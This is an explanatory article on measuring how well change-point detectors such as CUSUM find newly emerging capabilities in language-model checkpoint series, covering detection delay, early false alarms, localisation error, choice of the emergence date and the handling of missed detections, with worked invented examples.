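# Measuring how well change-point detectors find emerging capabilities: delay, early false alarms and timing error

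## What a detection experiment on an emerging capability records

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics used to find when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. It was developed in factories, where an inspector wants to know that a machine has slipped out of adjustment before it spoils much of the output. Researchers in artificial intelligence now apply the same methods to models in training, where the series is a model's score on some test and the change is the arrival of a new ability. To measure how well a detector works, an experimenter runs it on series where the time of arrival is known, and records that time, the time of the alarm, and the detector's estimate of when the ability arrived.

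### A capability along a training run

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters over many thousands of steps so that it predicts text better. Developers save a copy of the parameters at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint, and they can test it as if it were a finished model. The scores of successive checkpoints on one test make up a checkpoint series. If the test is overall prediction error, the series usually slopes down smoothly. A single task can look quite different, with scores flat near the level of guessing for much of the run and then a jump. Emergence here means that passage from absence to presence within one series. (The word also has a use for abilities that large models have and small ones lack. A series of successive model releases, with one entry per model, fits the same bookkeeping.)

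Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, give an example from real models. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints per run. One checkpoint is from the start of training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step up to 143,000. They studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the runs at each size differed only in the random seed. One task asked the model to continue a repeated string. The probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump happened at different points in training depending on the seed, and in some runs of the smaller models it never happened.

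Most series are noisier than that one, which follows a single prompt. A benchmark score averages over many questions, and it fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint even when the model's ability is barely changing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. A detector has to distinguish a rise from these fluctuations when the rise is only a few checkpoints old.

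If a capability can appear after a little more training, a clean test result halfway through is weak evidence about the finished model, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. An alarm shortens the time in which a model has a capability that nobody knows about, although it doesn't remove this problem. For systems already in use, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists responses that an alarm could trigger: recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review, or the suspension of a feature. During training, the natural equivalent would be to pause the run and test the model more fully before continuing.

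Some developers would also like a warning before the capability exists. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to provide one by watching for an internal mechanism that tends to form first. An alarm before the capability appears is a success in that kind of study, but the same alarm is an error if the detector is meant to report that the capability has arrived.

### Deciding live and looking back

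After each checkpoint, an online detector uses only the scores so far to decide whether to raise an alarm or wait for the next score. Offline analysis starts after the run ends and uses the whole series. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) write in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that online methods try to detect a change as soon as possible, while offline methods try to identify and locate changes in retrospect. A common offline method splits the series at every possible point, compares the scores before and after each split, and places the change where the two sides differ most.

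Baherwani and colleagues date emergence with a binary search over checkpoints. They first check whether the final checkpoint solves the task. If it does, they test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that must contain the switch from failure to success, and keep halving until they locate it. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it only works offline, because the first test needs a model that has finished training.

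A study can use a method designed for live monitoring and still analyze its data only afterward. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for example, applies CUSUM, which was invented for live inspection, to a language model's stored checkpoints to find when the model became sensitive to grammar. This dates the change but doesn't show how long a live monitor would have taken to detect it.

Later data can also affect an online result in less obvious ways, such as when the experimenter smooths the series with later scores or chooses the alarm level after seeing where the jump is. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026), which tests detectors on image models that abruptly lost something they had learned, avoids part of this problem by setting the alarm levels on separate control runs.

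### Notation

Number the checkpoints 1, 2, 3 and so on. Four symbols then cover most of what an experiment records.

- τ, the true change time, is the checkpoint at which the experimenter dates the emergence. In a simulation it is known by construction; in a real run it depends on a rule that the experimenter has to choose.
- T, the alarm time, is the first checkpoint at which the detector signals a change, using only the scores up to that point. If the detector never signals, T is infinite.
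- τ̂ ("tau hat"), the estimated change time, is the detector's estimate of when the change happened. It may lie well before the alarm.
- h, the threshold, is the level of evidence at which the detector raises the alarm.

The alarm time T and the estimated change point τ̂ are easy to confuse. If a doctor diagnoses an infection on Friday and concludes that it began on Monday, T is Friday and τ̂ is Monday. Some authors use one number for both. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019), for example, uses the alarm time as the estimate of the change point.

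Notation also varies between papers. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, write τ for the alarm and Γ for the change. Xie also writes τ for the alarm, but κ for the change. *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) uses τ for the delay between the two. Anyone copying a formula should first check what its τ stands for.

All these times are measured in checkpoints, which may not be evenly spaced. In a Pythia run, an alarm four checkpoints late is 4,000 steps late in the later part of training, but only 60 steps late near the start if the change is at step 4 and the alarm at step 64.

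### CUSUM, step by step

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the standard online detector and the easiest to follow by hand. It turns each score into a piece of evidence, positive if the score looks more like "capability present" and negative if it looks more like "capability absent", and keeps a running total that never drops below zero:

Zₙ = max(0, Zₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with Z₀ = 0, and an alarm at the first n for which Zₙ ≥ h.

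Here ℓₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of the n-th score, the logarithm of how probable that score is after the change divided by how probable it is before. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and scatter normally with a standard deviation of 10 points, around an average of 20 before the change and 30 after it. The ratio then simplifies to

ℓₙ = (score − 25) / 10.

The scores in this example are invented, and their scatter is much larger than the variation Heineman and colleagues measured, which keeps the arithmetic short. Scores above the midpoint of 25 add to the total, and scores below it subtract. In this example, h = 4, the true change comes at checkpoint 100, and the total is zero after checkpoint 96.

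| Checkpoint | Score | Evidence ℓ | Running total Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 18 | −0.7 | 0 (reset from −0.7) |
| 98 | 29 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 99 | 22 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 21 | −0.4 | 0 (reset from −0.3) |
| 101 | 31 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 102 | 39 | +1.4 | 2.0 |
| 103 | 33 | +0.8 | 2.8 |
| 104 | 38 | +1.3 | 4.1, alarm |

So T = 104. Before the change, the average piece of evidence is −0.5, and the reset keeps the total near zero. An occasional high score, like the 29 at checkpoint 98, raises the total only briefly. After the change, the average is +0.5 and the total climbs.

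The same table gives τ̂ = 101, because the total was last zero at checkpoint 100 and the unbroken run of evidence behind the alarm begins at the next checkpoint. This method has a statistical basis. As Xie, Zou and colleagues explain, the CUSUM total comes from trying every possible starting point for the change and keeping the one that makes the scores most probable. The estimate is one checkpoint late because the capability arrived at checkpoint 100, but the model happened to score badly there.

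The choice of threshold h affects both detection delay and false alarms. In one simulated series from the same survey, the average shifts at observation 500 by only a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations late. Lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112, almost 400 observations before the shift.

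The formula also requires a description of the scores after the change, which nobody watching a new capability really has. CUSUM has strong optimality properties when the descriptions of the scores before and after the change are both right, but here the "30 after" was a guess made in advance. Flynn and Yoo built a variant that needs only pre-change data for comparison. In their illustrations, each with a change at observation 200, plain CUSUM with full knowledge of both distributions raised its alarm at 212 and the variant at 225. These are single examples with different thresholds, so they show that the variant can work but not how much delay results from not knowing the post-change distribution.

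### Ten invented runs

A single run isn't enough to judge a detector, because a lucky streak of scores can trigger an alarm at any time, so an experiment uses many runs. The example below uses invented data from ten runs of 200 checkpoints each, and the capability emerges at τ = 100 in every run. Detector A is a CUSUM detector, and run 4 is the one worked out above.

| Run | Alarm time T | Estimated change time τ̂ | Outcome |
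|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 | Alarm before the change |
| 2 | 91 | 88 | Alarm before the change |
| 3 | 103 | 99 | Detection |
| 4 | 104 | 101 | Detection |
| 5 | 106 | 100 | Detection |
| 6 | 108 | 97 | Detection |
| 7 | 110 | 102 | Detection |
| 8 | 115 | 104 | Detection |
| 9 | 121 | 100 | Detection |
| 10 | never | none | Missed detection |

In run 10 the capability emerged, but the detector never raised an alarm. This can happen when the improvement is smaller than the detector is tuned for. If the average score rises from 20 to only 23, it remains below the midpoint of 25, so the running total keeps falling back to zero.

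The table records only the first alarm in each run. Other experiments also record later alarms. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures delay from the true change to the first alarm after it, and counts earlier alarms separately. Under that method, run 1 could have an ordinary delay as well as its early alarm at 62.

The example simplifies real experiments in two ways. First, its runs all share one change time. Howe trained thirty small models that differed only in their seed, and the capability emerged anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400. Second, the table contains no negative runs, in which the capability never emerges and every alarm is therefore false. Howe deliberately made fifteen of these, ten by removing from the training data the repetition that the capability depends on and five by using a network too shallow to develop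 it.

### Three measures

Three numbers summarise a table of this kind.

- The truncated detection delay, max(0, T − τ), is the number of checkpoints from the true change to the alarm, with any earlier alarm scored as zero.
- The pre-change false alarm probability, P(T < τ), is the chance that a run has an alarm before the true change, and the share of such runs in the experiment estimates it.
- The localisation error, |τ̂ − τ|, is the distance in checkpoints between the estimated and the true change time, in either direction.

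Run 4 has a delay of 4, no early alarm, and a localisation error of 1.

An experiment needs to record the false alarm probability as well as the delay, because a detector can achieve the lowest possible delay without looking at a single score. If it raises the alarm at checkpoint 1 in every run, its truncated delay is zero in all ten runs, but its false alarm probability is 1. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) similarly notes that, with no limit on false alarms, the best rule is to declare a detection in the first frame.

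Those two numbers don't measure how accurately the detector dates the change. Suppose the capability emerges at checkpoint 100, and a detector raises the alarm at checkpoint 101 in every run but dates the change to checkpoint 40. The detector is fast and never early, but a developer who trusted its date and went back to the last checkpoint without the capability would discard sixty others that also lacked it. Only the localisation error, which is 60 in every run, shows this problem. The localisation error isn't enough by itself either, because a detector that waits until checkpoint 200 and then correctly dates the change to checkpoint 100 has an error of zero, even though training is over by the time it raises the alarm.

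## When the capability is taken to have emerged

Detection delay, early alarms and localisation error all depend on τ, the time at which the capability is taken to have emerged, so a mistake in τ affects all three. In a simulation, τ is known because the experimenter plants the change. But the planted change is usually a clean step, and a detector that does well on clean steps may do worse on the changes in real training. In a real run, τ depends on the rule the experimenter chooses for deciding when the capability emerged.

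### Four rules for a real run

The simplest rule fixes a score in advance and sets τ at the first checkpoint that exceeds it. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule with thresholds of 50% and 80% correct. It covers 91 small tasks, such as copying a string or translating a word and then capitalising it, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The rule assumes that the chosen score marks real ability in every run. Under the 50% threshold, a run that climbs from zero and levels off at 45% never counts as showing emergence.

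A score can also cross the threshold too soon by chance. If the threshold is 25 in the invented CUSUM example, about 31% of the scores before the change exceed it, so the first crossing comes after about three checkpoints on average, although the capability arrives at checkpoint 100. One of Liu and colleagues' variants requires the score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. In the invented series, the scores would meet even that condition by chance after about 48 checkpoints on average. The variant works better on real benchmarks, where scores usually fluctuate much less. An experimenter who uses it should say whether τ is the first or the last of the three checkpoints.

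A relative threshold sets τ at the first checkpoint where the score reaches some fraction, say half, of the run's own best score. This helps with tasks on which no model gets close to full marks, but it assumes that the best score reflects real competence. If a model's best score is 4%, the rule sets τ at the first checkpoint where it reached 2%. Even a model that only guesses gets a τ, so the experiment has no negative runs, in which the capability never emerges. The rule also needs scores from the whole run, so nobody can apply it during training.

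Liu and colleagues compared absolute and relative thresholds by checking whether different models learned the tasks in the same order. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Over 36 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.86 with the 50% threshold and 0.79 with the 80% threshold held for three checkpoints. With relative thresholds, the average fell to 0.53 (half of the best score) and 0.50 (80% of the best score), and some pairs hardly agreed at all. This suggests that absolute thresholds capture something the models have in common, but it doesn't show that the dates are right. Part of the agreement may also come from tasks that models never learned. Liu and colleagues grouped these at the end of each model's order, so two models that fail the same tasks agree about them.

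Another rule uses the shape of the curve. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) applies it to induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head makes B a more likely continuation. The researchers measured how strongly each head attends to the right earlier token in a random sequence repeated twice. Over training, the best head's score stays flat, rises steeply and then levels off. They fitted three joined straight lines to this curve and took the first joint, or knot, as the emergence point.

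The knot marks the start of the rise, when the model still has very little of the ability. The rule assumes that the curve has these three phases, and the fit can return a knot even for a curve that never rises. Aoyama and colleagues therefore tested separately whether anything had emerged. They simulated random attention and excluded the models that read only 4, 8 or 16 tokens at a time, because these models scored no higher than chance could produce.

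The choice between a knot and a threshold can also affect whether a change in the training data appears to matter. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of training passages containing repeated word pairs, the rise became steeper but the knot didn't move significantly. A fixed threshold would have given an earlier emergence date for the steeper curves.

Baherwani and colleagues define emergence as the earliest step at which the model's most probable next token is correct. Their binary search over Pythia checkpoints, mentioned in the previous section, finds the first checkpoint that succeeds and the one before it, and they set τ at the midpoint between the two.

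Binary search only works if a capability, once gained, is not lost. Suppose a model solves a task from checkpoint 40 to checkpoint 60, loses the ability, and regains it for good at checkpoint 90. The search finds success at checkpoint 154 and failure at checkpoint 77, then continues only between those two. It dates emergence to around checkpoint 90, so an alarm at checkpoint 41 counts as false even though the model could do the task. A first-crossing rule would date emergence to checkpoint 40 and ignore the later loss, and a three-phase fit cannot represent a decline. Baherwani and colleagues found that capabilities, once gained, were not lost in their runs, but their tasks were elementary and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

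### When checkpoints are far apart

If a model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes at the next, the capability emerged somewhere in between. Late in a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so using the midpoint as the emergence date can be wrong by up to 500 steps in either direction. Liu and colleagues use checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart and date emergence to the first one above the threshold, so their dates can be late by almost 20 billion tokens. Tasks learned between the same two checkpoints also get the same τ. This matters for their finding that tasks built from simpler ones emerged no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases, because that count includes ties.

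Sometimes the capability is already present at the first checkpoint, which shows only that it emerged by then. Aoyama and colleagues ruled out the OLMo models for this reason. Their first checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens, and earlier studies had found induction heads forming between 64 million and 3 billion. Aoyama and colleagues instead trained their own models and saved early checkpoints every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion.

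The choice between the midpoint and the first success affects the delay. Suppose a Pythia model fails at step 60,000 and passes at step 61,000, and a detector raises the alarm at step 61,000. The delay is zero if τ is the first success and 500 steps if τ is the midpoint. Under the midpoint rule, a detector that uses only these checkpoints can't have a shorter delay without raising a false alarm.

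The false alarm count is the same under both rules, because any alarm up to step 60,000 is early and any alarm from step 61,000 on is not, wherever in the gap the capability emerged. But a detector that uses a signal recorded at every step, such as the training loss, could raise an alarm at step 60,700, and nobody could tell whether that alarm was early.

### Gradual change

Many capabilities emerge over a period rather than at a single moment. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task switched from failure to success at different points in a training run, which is one reason they studied one prompt at a time. A benchmark score averaged over hundreds of such prompts can rise gradually even if the model learns each one abruptly.

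Suppose the average score climbs in a straight line from 20 at checkpoint 90 to 30 at checkpoint 110. The onset is 90, the midpoint is 100 and the completion is 110, and any of them could serve as τ. Someone who wants the earliest sign of a dangerous ability would choose the onset, and someone who wants to know when the model became reliable would choose the completion. The CUSUM detector from the previous section gains evidence only from scores above 25, and the average doesn't reach 25 until checkpoint 100. If τ is the onset, the detector's delay therefore includes the ten checkpoints before the average score is high enough for evidence to build up.

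Detectors also have trouble with slow changes. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, points out that standard methods assume a change is instantaneous and complete. They can misdate a gradual change, or miss it entirely if they are still estimating what normal scores look like, because the estimate rises with the scores and no new score looks unusual. Browne's model treats the start and end of a gradual change as two separate change-points. On synthetic series and on brain recordings from epileptic seizures, it detected gradual changes faster and more accurately than conventional change-point models. Browne didn't test it on training runs, but an experimenter can similarly record when a capability starts to emerge and when it finishes.

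### Jumps that come from the metric

A score can also jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly. This possibility became prominent in a debate about model size rather than training time. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict the abilities that only larger models have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. For example, Quanta Magazine reported that they found larger models got progressively more digits right in addition problems, so the improvement was gradual when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

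*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If an answer has k parts, each independently right with probability s, and only a fully correct answer counts, the expected score is sᵏ. Suppose accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% at checkpoint 50 to 100% at checkpoint 150, and the experimenter sets τ where half the complete answers are right.

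| Digits in the answer | Accuracy per digit needed | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 71% | 92 |
| 5 | 87% | 125 |
| 10 | 93% | 137 |

The model improves identically in every row, but τ varies by 87 checkpoints. The rise also looks more sudden with longer answers. With ten digits, the score is still below 6% at checkpoint 100.

Later work suggests that metrics explain some of the jumps but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply to Schaeffer and colleagues which found that, on certain tasks, abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a particular level, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model, including the length of the words it produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews the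 evidence and concludes that sharp transitions occur in continuous metrics within single training runs. Baherwani and colleagues also saw jumps in a continuous metric, the probability of the correct token. However, they call a jump "abrupt" if it happens between one checkpoint and the next, and most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

An all-or-nothing metric can still be the right basis for τ. If a sum with one wrong digit is useless, τ should mark when the model starts getting whole sums right. But if the detector uses a different metric, a real improvement can trigger an alarm that counts as false. In the example above, a detector that tracks per-digit accuracy might raise the alarm at checkpoint 110, after a long improvement. If τ is based on complete ten-digit answers, that alarm is 27 checkpoints early.

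### The same alarms with a different τ

A small shift in τ can change the results a lot. With τ at 100, detector A raised an early alarm in two of the ten invented runs from the previous section. The truncated delays in the nine runs with an alarm total 67 checkpoints, an average of 7.4 per run.

Suppose another experimenter uses a slightly stricter threshold, which puts τ at 105. The alarms at 103 and 104 become false alarms, so the share of runs with an early alarm rises from 2/10 to 4/10. The delays for those two runs, previously 3 and 4, now count as zero. The delay for each of the five later alarms shrinks by 5 checkpoints. The total delay falls from 67 to 35, and the average falls from 7.4 to 3.9.

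The detector and its alarms did not change, but the measured delay fell by almost half and twice as many alarms counted as false. A reader who saw only one of these results would wrongly conclude that the detector had become faster or more error-prone.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare detectors across studies. Suppose a detector B raises each alarm five checkpoints later than A. With τ at 105, B has an early-alarm share of 2/10 and an average delay of 7.4, the same as A with τ at 100. If one study tested A with τ at 100 and another tested B with τ at 105, their results would be identical, even though B is slower in every run where it raises an alarm.

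### When τ comes from the detector's own input

A detector looks better than it is if the experimenter derives τ from the same scores that the detector uses. Suppose the detector raises its alarm at the first score above 25, and the experimenter also sets τ at the first score above 25. The alarm then always comes exactly at τ, so the delay and the false alarm probability are zero. The localisation error is also zero if the detector gives the alarm time as its estimate of the change. Yet in the invented series with a scatter of 10 points, this detector would usually raise its alarm within the first few checkpoints, more than 90 checkpoints before the capability emerges.

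Real cases are less extreme, but the cause is the same. A lucky high score can both trigger an early alarm and move τ earlier. The two errors partly cancel, so the alarm seems better timed than it was.

To reduce the problem, evaluators can split the test questions at random, give the detector the scores on one half and use the other half to date the emergence. Luck with a particular question then affects either the detector's scores or the emergence date, but not both. Fluctuations in the model itself still affect both, because the two halves test the same checkpoints.

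Running the detector on one measurement and taking τ from another separates the two further, but it can introduce a systematic gap. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose later than the attention score of its induction heads. Accuracy improves only when the correct token becomes the most probable one, so it doesn't change if that token rises from last to second place in a vocabulary of 50,257. For models trained on 16 sequences of 128 tokens per update, the knot given by their fitted equations is at about 10,400 updates for the attention score and about 48,100 for accuracy. If an experimenter ran a detector on the attention score and took τ from accuracy, an alarm raised soon after the attention score changed would count as false in most such runs.

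The size of this gap depends on how the model was trained. With the much larger updates used for Pythia, the same equations give about 410 and 450 updates. Both fall between the Pythia checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, so a test on those checkpoints couldn't tell them apart.

### Reporting a range

No rule gives the one correct τ for a real run, so an experimenter can report the results for each of a range of reasonable dates. The range could run from the last failed checkpoint to the first successful one, from the date given by a 50% threshold to the date given by an 80% threshold, or from the start of a gradual rise to its end. The results below are for detector A and the gradual rise described above, with the same alarms and estimates as before. The averages cover the nine runs with an alarm.

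| τ | Runs with an early alarm | Average truncated delay | Average localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (onset) | 1/10 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| 95 | 2/10 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| 100 (midpoint) | 2/10 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 105 | 4/10 | 3.9 | 11.0 |
| 110 (completion) | 6/10 | 1.8 | 16.0 |

A table like this shows which claims depend on the emergence date τ. For example, "most runs have no early alarm" is true for every τ up to 105 but false at 110, and "the average delay is under ten checkpoints" is true only from the midpoint onward.

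The experimenter should choose the range before running the detector. Here the localisation error is lowest at 100. In a real run, this would show only that 100 is close to the detector's own estimates, so it would not be evidence that 100 is the true date. Choosing τ to minimise the error would bring the circularity back.

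## Detection delay truncated at zero

The truncated delay, max(0, T − τ), replaces every negative delay with zero. An alarm exactly at τ also has a delay of zero, but it counts as a detection.

### Why early alarms score zero

Without the truncation, early alarms would cancel late ones. In the nine invented runs with an alarm, detector A's signed delays T − τ were −38, −9, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 21 checkpoints. These add up to 20, so the signed mean is 2.2. Detector A's actual detections took between 3 and 21 checkpoints, so this mean makes it look faster than it is. The alarm at checkpoint 62 lowers the total by 38 checkpoints, even though it did not speed up detection in the other runs.

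Truncation sets the first two delays to zero, and the mean is 7.4, as in the previous section. A very early alarm now counts the same as a slightly early one. But zero is also the best possible score, so early alarms still lower the mean.

### How false alarms lower the average

A short derivation shows by how much. Write (T − τ)⁺ for max(0, T − τ). This equals T − τ in every run where T ≥ τ, and zero in every other run. Only the runs without an early alarm add anything to the total, so the average over all runs is the share of such runs multiplied by their own average delay:

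E[(T − τ)⁺] = P(T ≥ τ) · E[T − τ | T ≥ τ].

E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given that". The factor P(T ≥ τ) is one minus the pre-change false alarm probability. Seven of detector A's nine alarms came after the change, and their delays average 67/7, or about 9.6 checkpoints. The identity gives 7/9 × 67/7 = 67/9, or about 7.4, as before.

Suppose we modify detector A to toss a coin at checkpoint 1, raise the alarm immediately on heads, and otherwise work as usual. On average, this halves the truncated delay from 7.4 to 3.7, although the coin toss provides no information about the model. The second factor, the conditional delay, stays at 9.6 because the coin is equally likely to cause a false alarm in runs with short and long delays.

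An ordinary false alarm can have the same effect. If run 9, with its delay of 21, had instead produced an alarm at checkpoint 50, the truncated mean would have dropped from 7.4 to 5.1. An experimenter who picks the threshold with the lowest truncated delay will therefore tend to pick one that is too low. Some researchers deal with this by combining delay and false alarms into a single loss function.

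### Averaging only the runs without a false alarm

Many experimenters instead report the conditional delay, which is defined only for alarms at or after the change. Kor, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection*, where they look for sudden shifts in the movement of crowds. The conditional delay measures how long the detector takes to raise an alarm if it hasn't raised one before the capability emerges.

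The remaining runs are a selected sample because the detector's early alarms determine which runs are excluded. Runs with noisy scores are more likely to trigger an early alarm, so they drop out of the average more often. A real change may also be hardest to see in these runs. The invented example below has five quiet runs and five noisy ones.

| | Early alarms | Delay in quiet runs | Delay in noisy runs | Conditional delay |
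|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 5 (all the noisy runs) | 8 | none left | 8 |
| Detector D | 0 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

C has the shorter conditional delay, but D is faster in every run where both detect the change. D's average is longer because it includes five difficult runs in which C raised a false alarm before the change. Comparing the detectors only on runs where neither raised an early false alarm would correct the ranking, with average delays of 8 checkpoints for C and 6 for D, but it would still leave out the noisy runs.

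Selection also happens when the capability emerges at different times in different runs, as it did in Howe's thirty small models. Later emergence leaves more time for a false alarm. If a detector has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, about 78% of runs with emergence at checkpoint 50 reach that checkpoint without one, but only 37% of runs with emergence at checkpoint 200 do. The conditional average therefore gives more weight to runs in which the capability emerged early. If the detector gets faster as it sees more of the normal scores, this weighting makes the detector look slower than it would over all the runs.

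### Worst-case delay

An average over runs also depends on which change times the experiment happened to include. Statisticians remove this dependence in two standard ways, both of which take the worst case over τ.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, introduced the stricter one. *Sequential change detection revisited*, a 2008 paper by Moustakides (2008), and *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2022) both state it as a formula. In the notation used here, with X₁, X₂ and so on for the scores, it is

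sup over τ of ess sup E[(T − τ)⁺ | X₁, …, X_{τ−1}].

Lorden's measure is the average delay when the capability emerges at the worst moment, after the most misleading scores. It is found by calculating the average delay for each possible change time and each possible history of scores before it, then taking the largest of these averages. "Sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no single value is largest, and "ess sup" means the same but ignores histories that have no chance of occurring.

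The alternative comes from Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*:

sup over τ of E[T − τ | T ≥ τ].

Pollak's measure is the conditional delay at the worst change time, which is the average delay over all score histories that didn't trigger an alarm before the capability emerged. It can never exceed Lorden's measure. It has to use the worst change time because, as *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) explains, no detector can have the shortest conditional delay for every change time at once.

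Both are still averages over the scores after the change, so the longest delay in an experiment, such as detector A's 21 checkpoints in run 9, estimates neither. Ten runs are also unlikely to include the worst history.

CUSUM carries only its running total forward, so its worst history is one that leaves the total at zero. In run 4, the total was 0.1 after checkpoint 99 and the alarm came at checkpoint 104. If the total had been 3.0, the same later scores would have taken it to 2.6, 3.2 and 4.6, and the alarm would have come at checkpoint 102.

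CUSUM also starts at a total of zero, so if the scores are independent, a change after the worst history is no harder to detect than a change at checkpoint 1. This is why Lorden's and Pollak's measures give the same number for CUSUM, a result that Xie and colleagues report. It also makes the number easy to simulate, since the experimenter can plant the change at the first checkpoint in every run. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a similar shortcut in *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms*, where the average delay after an immediate change is an upper bound on Lorden's measure for their adaptive version of CUSUM. The shortcut doesn't work for a detector that has to learn what normal scores look like from the first part of the run, because a change at checkpoint 1 leaves it no normal scores to learn from.

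Lorden's measure also removes one advantage of false alarms. A history that has already triggered an alarm has a delay of zero, so adding more such histories doesn't reduce the maximum delay. A detector that always raises the alarm at checkpoint 1 still gets a perfect score, so both Lorden's and Pollak's problems also require a minimum average time to a false alarm when no change occurs.

Moustakides disputes the common criticism that Lorden's measure is too pessimistic, arguing that it and Pollak's measure make different assumptions about what causes the change. Pollak's measure assumes that the change time is independent of the earlier scores, while Lorden's allows it to depend on them.

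Pollak's assumption is reasonable if the capability emerges in training at a point set by the random seed and the data order, and the earlier scores are only noise around the guessing level. But if the developers respond to a run of low scores by adding more relevant training data, the capability tends to emerge just after that run, when the CUSUM total is at or near zero, so Lorden's measure fits better.

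Moustakides also warns that experimenters who set the time of a simulated change independently of the scores are adopting Pollak's assumption, perhaps without noticing. A comparison of detectors on such simulations will tend to favour those that rely on the assumption.

Experiments with many seeds usually average the delay over the emergence times that the seeds produced, which is less severe than either worst case. This resembles an older approach by Shiryaev, who treated the change time as random with a known distribution. This average is the most relevant one if future runs will resemble those in the experiment. A worst case is safer for a larger model or a new training recipe, whose emergence times nobody has seen yet.

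### Missed detections

Detector A missed the capability in run 10, so its delay for that run is infinite, and one infinite delay makes the mean infinite. To get a finite mean, an experimenter has to drop the run or assign it a finite delay.

Dropping the missed run gives the mean of 7.4 used so far. Dropping misses rewards a detector for missing its hardest cases. If a higher threshold had made the detector miss run 9 as well and changed nothing else, the mean over the remaining eight runs would have fallen to 5.8.

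A missed change is usually given a delay equal to the remaining length of the run, because the capability went unnoticed for at least that long. Detector A's runs have 200 checkpoints and the change comes at checkpoint 100, so its one miss counts as a delay of 100. The mean over all ten runs is then 16.7, and more than half of it comes from the missed run. The mean also depends on how long the experimenter chose to train, as the table shows for runs of three different lengths with the same scores up to checkpoint 121.

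| Treatment of run 10 | Truncated mean | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Run ends at checkpoint 150, miss counts as 50 | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| Run ends at checkpoint 200, miss counts as 100 | 16.7 | 20.9 |
| Run ends at checkpoint 1,000, miss counts as 900 | 96.7 | 120.9 |

The identity still holds in each row. With run 10 included, eight of the ten runs have no early alarm, and 8/10 × 20.9 = 16.7.

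This choice can matter a lot with real data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested detectors that monitor a language model's answer as it is being written and try to raise an alarm when the model starts to make things up. The delay is the number of tokens between the first invented one and the alarm. Itkin set every detector to the same false alarm rate, one per 100 truthful tokens on average. The best detectors caught under a third of the hallucinations, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

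Counting misses can also change how detectors rank. In Itkin's comparison, a recurrent network combined with CUSUM had the shortest delay, 11.5 tokens, but caught only 24% of onsets. A simpler classifier that judges each token separately took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%. If every miss were counted as the same fixed delay, the simpler classifier would have the lower average once that delay exceeded about 28 tokens.

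*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in a simulated moon lander, also records a missed alarm as if it came at the last step of the episode. The fault starts at step 166 and episodes last at most 500 steps, so a miss counts as a delay of at most 333 steps. The same miss would count as a shorter delay if the episode were shorter or the fault started later. Averaging over runs with different amounts of time left therefore makes some misses look minor only because the run was nearly over.

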